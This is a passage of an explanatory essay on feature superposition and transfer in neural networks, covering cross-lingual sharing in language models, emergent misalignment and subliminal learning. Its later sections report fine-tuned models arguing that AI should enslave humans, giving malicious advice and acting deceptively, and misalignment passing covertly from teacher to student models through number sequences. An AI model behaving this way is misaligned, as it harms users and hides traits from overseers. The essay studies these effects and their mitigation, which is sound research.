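The lumpers were better at answers that could be worked out from the rule, but worse at remembering individual plants and at recalling whether a plant came from the first or second half of the experiment (76% correct, against 90%). These weaker memories make it unlikely that the lumpers did better on the rule simply because they were paying more attention. In the networks, the planes for the two tasks were 0.5° apart with small starting weights and 75° apart with large ones. Holton and colleagues recorded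 only behaviour, so it is unknown whether people's brains differ in the same way.

Learning two tasks together can be harder at first when the tasks are similar. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (2025), Menghi, Johnston and colleagues had 54 people learn two tasks in alternating trials. In one task, whether a seed would grow depended on the amounts of water and light, and in the other it depended on the seed's position on a map. People whose tasks shared an underlying structure got 60% of the training trials right, compared with 67% for those whose tasks had different structures. By the final test, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

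Networks reproduced this result only under certain conditions. When the inputs for the two tasks had orthogonal directions, matching structures made no difference. When the directions were identical, matching structures made learning much faster, because the network could treat both tasks as one. When the directions overlapped partly, matching structures made learning slower, because the network had to separate the two sets of inputs, and this took longer if the tasks were alike.

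The training-step formula would predict the opposite, but it applies to one feature at a time, whereas these participants saw both sets of features on every trial and had to ignore one. Menghi and colleagues suggest that the order of training may also explain why their results differ from those of Holton and colleagues, since learning one task first gives the learner something to reuse. Holton and colleagues give the example of someone whose French helps them learn Italian quickly, but who then starts to use Italian words when speaking French.

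## Language models that use in one language what they learned in another

A language model trained on many languages can often use in one of them what it learned in another. In 2019, Pires and colleagues found this transfer in multilingual BERT, an early example, even between languages with no words in common. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) recounts later work which found that larger models develop shared representations of different languages, although nothing in their training explicitly rewards this.

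As in the earlier example of English and French insults, the transfer could come from one feature that all the languages share or from separate features with overlapping directions.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for features shared between languages in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small". To trace how it reached the answer, they used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates part of the model's computation with 30 million rarely active features.

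In all three languages, features for smallness and for antonyms helped activate features for largeness, while other features represented the language. Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. Only ten had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams of the computation for all three languages.

A feature can be active without affecting the answer, so they also intervened in the model itself:

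- When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- When they replaced the features that detect the language, the answer kept its meaning but changed language.

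The model therefore represents the operation, the word and the language separately enough that changing one leaves the others intact, much as in a factorised representation.

The first swap also helps to distinguish shared features from overlapping ones, though not perfectly. It needed synonym features at about six times their normal strength, and pushing that hard along one direction also changes the reading of every feature that overlaps with it. If French had its own synonym feature, with an overlap of 0.5 with the English one, a push of 6 along the English feature would produce a reading of 3 on the French one. French would then need about twice as strong a push as English, if the two features affect the answer equally. But the answer changed at about four times normal strength in each language, which fits a shared feature better.

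Different operations overlapped, however. The directions that the transcoder uses to detect synonym and antonym features all had positive inner products with each other, although the two kinds of feature have opposite effects on the answer. By the training-step formula, training on antonyms would then also affect how the model handles synonyms. That would help if the model was learning that an adjective comes next, but not if it was learning which adjective to choose.

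To find out how common sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs with their translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The versions shared a much larger proportion of features in the middle layers than in the first and last layers, which were highly language-specific. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of features that a smaller model does. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, two pairs that don't share an alphabet.

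English still has a special position in the model, because the multilingual features often have stronger direct connections to English output words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the tracing method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### How sharing develops

Claude's training data are not public, so it is hard to tell whether the shared features depend on English dominating the data. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) controlled the data by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores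 1.

In models with 12 layers, the scores rose towards the middle and fell again near the output. This happened whether English made up 90% of the data or 20%, and also in a model trained without English. In a smaller model with four layers, all layers had similar scores.

Sharing also takes time to develop. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed the multilingual model BLOOM-560M through training. After 1,000 steps, a simple classifier could identify the language of a text from any layer's activations. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was only 57% in the first layer, and lower in the middle layers than near the output. Over the same period, the neurons that best predicted a concept in one language increasingly predicted it in others. Riemenschneider and Frank could make the trained model write about a concept in English by activating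 neurons they had identified for it from Spanish text.

One explanation for this sharing is compression, in which a model with limited capacity merges its representations of "house" because it has no room for a separate one in every language. If limited capacity were the main cause, smaller models should share more across languages, but Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than its smaller counterpart. This comparison doesn't isolate capacity, because larger models are often also trained for longer or on more data.

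Language models also share grammar between languages, but with limits. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features for grammatical concepts in several languages, and changing these features altered the model's behaviour in different languages. But *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) found limits on sharing and transfer in very small models, especially for less similar languages, and suggests that larger models might not have them.

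### Which languages help which

As part of 774 training experiments, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how much training on one language improves a model in another. Identifying features active in both languages does not measure this effect. They trained a model with 2 billion weights on 42 billion tokens of one language, the target, and recorded its loss. They then trained another model on equal amounts of the target and a second language, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss on the target.

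| Tokens needed with two languages | Of which in the target language | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| 42 billion | 21 billion | 1 |
| 63 billion | 31.5 billion | 0.5 |
| 84 billion | 42 billion | 0 |
| 105 billion | 52.5 billion | −0.5 |

A score of 0 means the text in the second language neither helped nor hurt. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 matrix from other training results.

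English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 target languages in the main comparison, followed by French with 16 and Spanish with 13. Related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian, or Indonesian and Malay, helped each other. Pairs with the same script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Sharing a language family also helped, but less than sharing a script. Both averages are negative because the score combines any help from the second language with the loss in performance from fitting both into one model.

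The effect of script suggests that shared word pieces explain some of the transfer between languages, but they cannot explain all of it. Languages with the same alphabet have many word pieces in common, so the model receives some identical inputs and needs no special arrangement of features to transfer between them. However, multilingual BERT transferred even without common words. Hebrew was among the five most helpful languages for 11 targets, although few languages use its script. In BLOOM, Riemenschneider and Frank found closely aligned neurons for Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related but have different scripts.

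One language often helped another without being helped as much in return. Across all pairs, the score in one direction had almost no correlation with the score in the other (−0.11), though pairs with the same script and family were more symmetric. The overlap of two features is the same in both directions, but the asymmetry is no more evidence against overlapping features than against shared ones. With either kind, small training steps on the two languages lower each other's loss equally, because both effects depend on the same inner product of gradients. The asymmetry must therefore build up over many steps or come from the way the score converts loss into tokens, since a given reduction in loss corresponds to more tokens in a language where progress has slowed.

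### The cost of adding languages

In 2019, Conneau and colleagues found that adding languages to a model of fixed size first improved its performance on languages with little data, but eventually made performance worse overall. They called this the *curse of multilinguality*. Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula to the trade-off:

loss = constant + A·K^0.11 / N^α + B·K^(−0.04) / D^β

*K* is the number of languages, *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of training tokens per language. The other letters are fitted constants. The first exponent is positive, so each added language takes up some of the model's capacity. The second is negative, so each language needs slightly less data as more are added, which is the benefit of transfer.

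To support four times as many languages without a higher loss, the model needs about 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much data in total, which is 32% less text per language. Four separate models of the original size would need four times the weights and data, so the languages must have a good deal in common.

Multilingual models also perform worse for reasons other than interference between languages. A model trained on only one language was less efficient if its vocabulary also had to cover the others. Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, found several factors that may act together. Multilingual models consistently matched people's judgements of ambiguous English and Spanish words less well than related models trained on one language. Their embeddings were spread less evenly over the available directions,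 they paid less attention to helpful context, and they split words into more pieces. These differences together statistically accounted for the gap, but only the uneven spread of embeddings concerns crowded directions, and the study did not vary any of the factors to test its effect.

### What the measurements can separate

If transfer came from overlapping features, closely related languages should help each other more, because their features would have more similar directions. Measurements show that closely related languages do help each other more, but this could also happen if transfer came from shared features and related languages had more of them in common.

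*Qwen-Scope* (2026) identifies the features in two Qwen3 models that are most active in toxic text in each of 13 languages. Closely related languages shared more of these features. The English features could also detect toxic text in Russian and French, but worked less well in Arabic and Chinese and worst in Amharic. The model with 8 billion weights shared more features between languages, and its features transferred better, than the model with 1.7 billion. However, the detector counts any activation above zero, so an English feature might sometimes respond to French text because it overlaps with a feature specific to French.

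Simplicity also predicts more transfer between more similar languages. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, and connecting a shared version to each language takes another 600. With two languages, separate rules take 2,000 bits and a shared one takes 2,200, so separate rules are simpler. With four languages, separate rules take 4,000 bits and a shared one takes 3,400. If the languages are so similar that each connection takes only 100 bits, sharing is simpler even for two. We therefore can't use relatedness to decide which of the three explanations is right.

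In the word autoencoder, overlaps between related words faded as the layer became wider. If transfer between languages depended on overlaps of that kind, larger models should transfer less, but the larger Qwen3 model transferred more. Transfer could still depend on overlaps that remain in wide layers because they help with prediction, as in word embeddings. Adding languages harms larger models less, which fits structured superposition but also fits any explanation in which languages compete for weights. Longpre and colleagues varied the total number of weights rather than the width alone.

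Small models are a problem for the idea that a preference for short descriptions explains transfer. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), models with 87 million to 620 million weights learned from English and Chinese Wikipedia. They did little better than comparison models whose tokenizers kept the two languages apart, and they learned English less efficiently than models trained on English alone. A shared account of grammar and facts would presumably be shorter than two separate ones, yet the models had not learned much of one. More data or a larger model might change that, as the paper also suggests, but a preference for short descriptions does not explain the delay.

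Harrasse and colleagues trained models with about 178 million weights, within the same range, and found many multilingual features in the models' middle layers. The languages, data and measurement were all different. The difference in measurement matters because a feature can be active in two languages without making the second one much easier to learn.

Similar geometry also does not ensure that features have the same function in different languages. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders to give similar activations for the same mathematical problem in different languages. This made the representations more alike in nearly every layer, but tests that swapped the values of shared features between languages found that it did not consistently make the features more interchangeable.

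Sharing can also change what a model has learned about the first language. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained 40 models, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages. Across 32 comparisons, adding a second language shifted the positions of English concepts by more than the English-only models differed from each other. For example, a bilingual model may place "wedding dress" differently on a scale from red to white. Either a shared "wedding dress" feature that learns from both languages or two overlapping features could produce such a shift.

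The evidence is strongest for shared features, because swapping them changes the answer in several languages at once. But the swaps show how a finished model uses its features. They do not show that training on one language improved another through those features, or how much overlap added. (Sparse autoencoders and transcoders may also merge or split a model's real features.)

### Gradients that add up

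None of this explains why training should favour a feature that serves several languages over a separate one for each. In 2026, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues proposed in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* that when many examples push the weights in the same direction, their gradients add up, and the model learns a solution that works for all of them. "Superposition" in the title refers to this adding up, not to overlapping features.

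A calculation shows why common gradients have an advantage. Suppose each example's gradient is the sum of a common part of size *s* and an individual part of size *u*, and the individual parts point in unrelated directions. Over *N* examples, the common parts add up to N·s, but the individual parts largely cancel, leaving only about √N·u. With 10,000 examples, the common total is about ten times the individual total, even if each common part is only a tenth the size of the individual part.

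The same reasoning applies to languages. If five languages each supply a fifth of the data, a feature useful in all of them receives about five times as much training as a feature useful in only one. The shared feature should therefore develop faster, which would explain how sharing can arise even when the model has room for five separate features. It would also explain why sharing is harder between distant languages, since the model must first represent their texts similarly enough for their gradients to agree.

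Mircea and colleagues test their proposal on *circuits*, groups of components that carry out a computation together, and report that it can explain how they emerge and generalise. This is evidence about general solutions within language models, but not a direct test of transfer between languages.

The idea is older than this proposal. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) credits Chatterjee (2020) with observing that training consistently amplifies signals that generalise. Signals for memorising particular passages interfere with each other, so a model learns a repeated passage when it appears and partly forgets it while training on others. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which gradients from different examples conflict. Worse performance on some examples then cancels out improvement on others, which slows learning, though less so in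 larger models. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, argues that fine-tuned models also often learn broad concepts common to many examples, and looks for them by splitting training gradients into a few recurring components.

Shared features and overlapping features can both produce common gradients, so common gradients alone can't show which kind a model has. Researchers could remove the common part of the English and French gradients during training, which should slow the development of shared features and weaken transfer. To separate the contribution of overlap, they would also need to intervene on the feature directions themselves.

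## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a language model broadly

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished language model, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset. What the model learns there can transfer to other tasks where it is unwanted. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not tell the user about them. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. *Emergent misalignment* is this effect, in which training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes it behave harmfully across many others.

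Insecure code is one of several kinds of training data that can cause broad misalignment. Wang et al. fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on incorrect answers had this effect in every field, and training on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

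Emergent misalignment gives the overlap account its most direct test in language models, because researchers have measured the directions that are supposed to overlap.

### Spillover from one feature to another

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, suppose that fine-tuning strengthens a target feature, such as one for insecure code. The activations then change by about α·d_target, where d_target is the feature's direction and α is the size of the push. This changes the reading of any other feature *j* by

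Δf_j ≈ α · ⟨d_j, d_target⟩

They call this *gradient spillover*. If α is 10 and a toxic feature has an overlap of 0.2 with the target, the toxic feature's reading rises by 2. The formula resembles the one for a single training step, except that training here changes the activations instead of a readout. The formula is a rough approximation. Some of the sparse autoencoders in the study treat a feature as inactive until its reading passes a threshold, so a small increase might have no effect.

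Minegishi and colleagues measured the overlaps using published sparse autoencoders for five open models. They ran examples of secure and insecure code through each model and picked the 100 features whose activity correlated most strongly with the label "insecure", and another 100 for "secure". They chose 100 toxic features in the same way, using texts with very high and very low toxicity scores. They measured how close two groups were by taking each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other group and averaging these values.

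In Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, this average was 0.209 between insecure-code and toxic features, and 0.047 between secure-code and toxic features. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, and the highest of 100 such cosines averages about 0.05. The secure-code features are therefore about as close to the toxic ones as expected by chance, and the insecure-code features are much closer. Features for incorrect health, career and legal advice were closer still, at 0.254 to 0.280.

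Minegishi and colleagues also used closeness to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure examples, removed the half whose activations were most similar to the toxic directions, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. The last column of the table gives perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts insecure code better.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
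|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
| Half removed by a language-model judge | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

Filtering by closeness does not seem to have mostly removed insecure examples, since the filtered model's perplexity on insecure code was about the same as that of a model trained with a random half of the examples removed. If it had, any detector of insecure code would have worked as well. The judge's filter seems to have reduced the model's ability to predict insecure code more. In Gemma-2 9B, filtering by closeness cut the misaligned answers from 62 to 27, while random removal cut them only to 53.

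The filter measures how similar an example's activations are to a toxic direction. That similarity could come from overlap between a code feature and a toxic feature, or from a toxic feature being active on the example, so the filter is useful but doesn't test spillover specifically.

### The prediction across five models

If spillover causes the misalignment, models with closer features should be more misaligned after the same training. Minegishi and colleagues report a strong relationship within the Gemma family, but it breaks down when the other two models are included:

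| Model | Insecure–toxic similarity | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Secure–toxic similarity | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.303 | 35 | 0.045 | 11 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 97 | 0.047 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 63 | 0.044 | 16 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 81 | 0.076 | 11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 6 | 0.051 | 0 |

Llama has by far the highest similarity but gives fewer misaligned answers than three of the other models. gpt-oss has the second-lowest similarity and gives the second-most misaligned answers. Across all five models, the correlation between similarity and misaligned answers is about 0.03, though five models are too few to establish much either way.

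Gemma-2 2B gave 56 misaligned answers after training on *secure* code, more than Llama gave after training on insecure code, although the features of secure code are no closer to the toxic ones than chance. Something other than this overlap must be producing many of the misaligned answers, perhaps general damage from fine-tuning a small model. Subtracting the secure-code counts from the insecure-code counts leaves 41 for Gemma-2 2B, 47 for 9B and 6 for 27B, so even within the Gemma family the order no longer follows similarity.

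Fine-tuning on bad advice also reverses the ranking of the two smaller Gemma models by number of misaligned answers. After fine-tuning on incorrect health advice, the 9B model gave 546 misaligned answers and the 2B model gave 297. The 9B model also gave more than the 2B model after fine-tuning on incorrect career or legal advice.

In defence of the hypothesis, cosines from different model families are hard to compare because the sparse autoencoders have between about 16,000 and 46,000 features, and different groups trained them on different data. The measure is also cruder than the formula because it keeps only each feature's closest match and ignores negative overlaps. The total push on a toxic feature would depend on all its overlaps and on how much training strengthened each target feature.

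The counts are not very reliable either, because they come from eight questions, with GPT-4o as the judge and fixed cut-offs for coherence and alignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that rates from this kind of test depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-offs, and can fail to separate misalignment from a loss of ability. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the length of the training responses largely explained how quickly misaligned models seemed to recover.

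Minegishi and colleagues describe their analysis as "primarily correlational". They haven't moved the directions closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changes, so the closeness could be a by-product of something else.

### Overlap or related meaning

Shared meaning is one possible explanation. A well-behaved assistant should avoid both insecure code and abusive language, so a model might represent both partly through a common feature such as "harmful". Suppose each direction has a component of 0.46 along "harmful" and the rest is at right angles to everything else. The cosine between them is then 0.46², or 0.21, almost exactly the figure for Gemma-2 2B. Training on insecure code would strengthen "harmful", and abusive language with it, without any overlap between separate features.

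The average cosine could be 0.209 even if most of the features were not close. Suppose 17 of the 100 insecure-code features were also on the list of 100 toxic features. Each would have a cosine of 1 with itself, and if the other 83 averaged 0.047, the secure-code level, the overall average would be 0.209. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why researchers should exclude features that appear on both lists before they attribute the result to superposition.

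A shortage of dimensions would not explain cosines this far above chance. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the features are close because they occur together, since people who discuss careless code on informal forums often use abusive language. They offer this as an intuition and do not measure it. Features that occur together also don't always get similar directions, as the toy networks showed.

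A prompt's closeness to the fine-tuning data can predict how misaligned a model's answers will be, without reference to superposition. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took the original model's activations for each test prompt and measured their distance from the average activations for the fine-tuning prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how evil its answers were on 822 prompts. Answers tended to be less evil on prompts further from the fine-tuning data. The rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

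These correlations are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. For the three advice datasets, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. That pattern was not strong for insecure code, yet distance still predicted the scores. This result would be expected if similar activations carry learning from one prompt to another. But as with the chimpanzee and the gorilla, the similarity could come from shared features, overlapping features or both.

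Their experiments also show that the format of the training data matters. When they rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, and kept the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. So "insecure code" and "toxic" are probably too coarse to describe what fine-tuning strengthens, since a direction may also represent the style of a request.

### Why the broad solution can be the easier one

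A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave normally. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) ask why training doesn't produce this behaviour.

A model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned more broadly. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the researchers' model misaligned on about 40% of general questions. Mixing in good advice from other fields helped little because by the time the general misalignment had disappeared, the model had hardly learned to give bad medical advice. The researchers therefore penalised any change in the model's output probabilities outside medicine, using the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ). The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned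 answers to the general ones.

They then compared the narrow solution with the general one in three ways:

- **Efficiency.** They rescaled each solution's added weights to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually needed a smaller norm to reach its best result.
- **Stability.** They replaced part of each solution with random noise at right angles to it. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level.
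- **Persistence.** They took a narrowly trained model, removed the penalty and continued training on medical advice alone. The model became broadly misaligned again.

The first result is another example of the simplicity bias. The general solution's lower *loss* on medical data is harder to explain, because both solutions give bad advice there. One possible reason is that the narrow solution has to detect when a question is medical, and the usual loss for language models heavily penalises rare, confident mistakes. Suppose the general solution always gives the expected bad word a probability of 0.8. Its loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Suppose the narrow solution does better on 95% of examples, giving that word a probability of 0.9, but gives it only 0.01 on the rest, where it fails to detect the topic. Its average loss is then higher, at 0.33.

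This account needs no overlap, but it is compatible with it. In a linear readout, overlap can be the very thing that makes the narrow solution expensive. Suppose training has to raise the answer for a target feature by 1, and all directions have length one. The smallest change that does this is a step of length 1 along the target's direction, which also changes the answer for every overlapping feature. To leave *K* other answers alone, the step must be at right angles to all of their directions. If these are orthogonal to each other and each has an overlap of *c* with the target, the shortest possible step has length

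1 / √(1 − K·c²)

With an overlap of 0.2, protecting one other feature raises the length by 2%, protecting ten raises it by 29%, and protecting twenty more than doubles it. A single overlap of the size that Minegishi and colleagues measured would therefore hardly matter, but many together could make general misalignment clearly the shorter solution. Spillover and efficiency would then be two descriptions of the same geometry. However, the calculation uses only inner products, so a shared "harmful" component would have the same effect.

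Soligo and colleagues also report that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction for general misalignment, and that this direction has more influence than the narrow one on text like that used in pre-training. Li and colleagues dispute how far the convergence goes. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model made it more misaligned. The convergence may therefore hold only among datasets with a similar format, in which case there is no single efficient solution common to all the harmful datasets.

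### Adding or blocking a direction

Changing a model's activations along these directions gives better evidence about cause. Wang et al. used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and tested each by *steering*, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. Ten stood out because adding their directions made the original model misaligned and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less so.

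The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several other features respond to sarcasm or satire. Wang et al. suggest that the model learns such characters from its pre-training text, and that fine-tuning then strengthens them because they make the bad answers in the training data more likely. In this shared-feature explanation, the behaviour spreads because a character that gives bad advice about cars also does other bad things.

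The toxic persona feature is unlikely to be the full explanation. Steering with it produced illegal suggestions but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did. No fine-tuned model's behaviour exactly matched the effects of any one feature, so several features must act together. Their directions are more similar to one another than those of random features, though far from identical. This overlap might help explain why they become active together, but so might training data that suits all of them.

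Li and colleagues object to the persona explanation because a fine-tuned model misbehaves less on prompts further from its training data, whereas a model told to be evil shows no such decline. This is evidence against fine-tuning switching the model's character completely, but it seems to me weaker evidence against fine-tuning making the persona more active on some prompts than others.

Steering a finished model also doesn't show how it learned its behaviour. To find that out, researchers have to intervene during fine-tuning. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) starts with a set of features that cause misalignment and adds a penalty whenever training pushes one of them in the harmful direction beyond its level in the original model. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, so the model must normally learn misalignment through these features or something closely tied to them. With prolonged training,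 however, the misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers that the penalty didn't cover.

*Preventative steering* does the reverse by adding the unwanted direction throughout fine-tuning. If the added direction already pushes the model towards flattery, for example, fine-tuning should build less of that tendency into the weights. When the developers remove the direction afterwards, the model should be less flattering than it would otherwise have been. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tests this method for flattery and hallucination at a range of strengths, and checks whether the treated models become more likely to comply with harmful requests.

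Both methods change how active a direction is, but not how much it overlaps with other directions. They can show that the learned change works through a toxic feature, but not whether spillover strengthened that feature or the training data activated it directly. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change how much the code and toxic directions overlap while keeping both features available.

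### A preference for owls, passed on through numbers

In the cases so far, the training data and the unwanted behaviour are at least loosely related in meaning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found transfer without any such relation. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

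Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the numbers' features lie close to the owl features. If they are right and that closeness comes from the data, as in structured superposition, two models trained on the same text should have roughly the same overlaps. A student should then learn the preference for owls about as well from another such model's numbers as from those of a teacher that shares its starting weights.

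Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The versions trained on the same text but could differ in their starting weights, the order of the text or both. For each teacher and student, Tang and colleagues compared the student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal with that of control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

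| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Typical rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Preferences passed between models with different starting weights more often than chance would explain. This contradicts earlier accounts such as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights. But the effect was about 40 times smaller in the last row than in the first, although the training text was the same. The links between numbers and animals must therefore depend heavily on chance details of training, much as the random starting weights determined which features became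 neighbours in the toy networks with unrelated features.

Shared starting weights sometimes matter less. In a second family of models, OLMo, the typical rise was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model, 2.1 points when they shared only their starting weights, and 3.4 points when they shared only their training text. When the student instead learned from the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities, teachers identical to the student had no consistent advantage. That list can include the probabilities of the animal words themselves, so this kind of teaching doesn't have to rely on accidental links.

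Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give a more detailed account of how the student picks up the preference from the numbers. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in roughly one direction. That shift makes the teacher more likely to mention the animal in conversation and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher, the student learned almost none of the preference. When they undid the corresponding change in the student, it lost more than half of its preference.

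When the researchers steered teachers along *random* directions with no recognisable meaning, students learned those directions too. So numbers can transmit a direction that has no meaningful relation to them, as long as it affects them in a way that the student's weights can reproduce. In another model, the direction for the same animal affects different numbers. Steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen, a model from Alibaba, had written with that trait.

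Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the surrounding text. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left the prompt out, compared with 8.9% before training. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights, so LoRA is not strictly necessary.

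Once a student has picked up a preference, it seems to spread to others with related meanings, even though the original link from numbers to an animal may be an accident of one model's weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the effect reaches clusters of similar traits, and that a student sometimes gains more of a related trait than of the teacher's own. Nief and colleagues noticed that when a teacher loved dragonflies, its students often liked bees.

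## Experiments that change the overlap, and the tests still missing

In most of the cases so far, nobody controlled the overlaps, so if overlap and transfer are correlated, a third factor could be causing both. A few experiments do change the overlaps and record the result, but none measures transfer to a new task.

### Setting the overlaps through the data

A change to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Changes designed to fool one network often fool another network trained separately. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show that overlap between features can explain both effects.

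In their simplest task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the evidence into a few dimensions and scores each class by an inner product with that class's direction. The most effective small change for moving the answer from class A to class B alters the evidence for each class *i* roughly in proportion to

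⟨w_i, w_B⟩ − ⟨w_i, w_A⟩

This depends only on the overlaps. The changes that a gradient search found had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones.

The pentagon shows why such a change may fail on a second network. Suppose one network arranges five classes around the ring in the order A, B, C, D, E, and another uses the order A, C, E, B, D. The table shows the results of applying the first network's best change to both networks.

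| Class | Change in its evidence | Effect on B's lead over A, first network | Effect on B's lead over A, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.69 | +0.48 | +1.25 |
| B | +0.69 | +0.48 | +1.25 |
| C | +1.12 | +1.25 | −1.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −1.12 | +1.25 | −1.25 |

In the first network, B gains about 3.5 on A, mostly through classes C and E, which are neither the old answer nor the new one. In the second network, the effects cancel exactly.

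Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement by changing which inputs tended to occur together. They packed seven classes into two dimensions and compared 45 pairs of networks in each condition. With independent inputs, the arrangement varied from one network to the next, and only 5% of the changes that fooled one network also fooled the other. When the inputs occurred in pairs, the share rose to 33%. When the correlations ran in a circle through all the classes, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and the share was 98%.

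The correlations in the data therefore determined the overlaps, which determined how the networks behaved. But inputs that occurred in pairs got orthogonal directions, as in the earlier toy networks, so the correlations did not make related features similar.

When every class had its own dimension, the directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attempts to fool the network succeeded. As Shi and colleagues point out, this control changes the width relative to the number of classes, so it doesn't isolate overlap. Two other controls kept the width fixed. In one, adding classes made the networks steadily easier to fool. In the other, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to be orthogonal to all the others, and attacks between the other classes didn't change the network's evidence for the orthogonal class.

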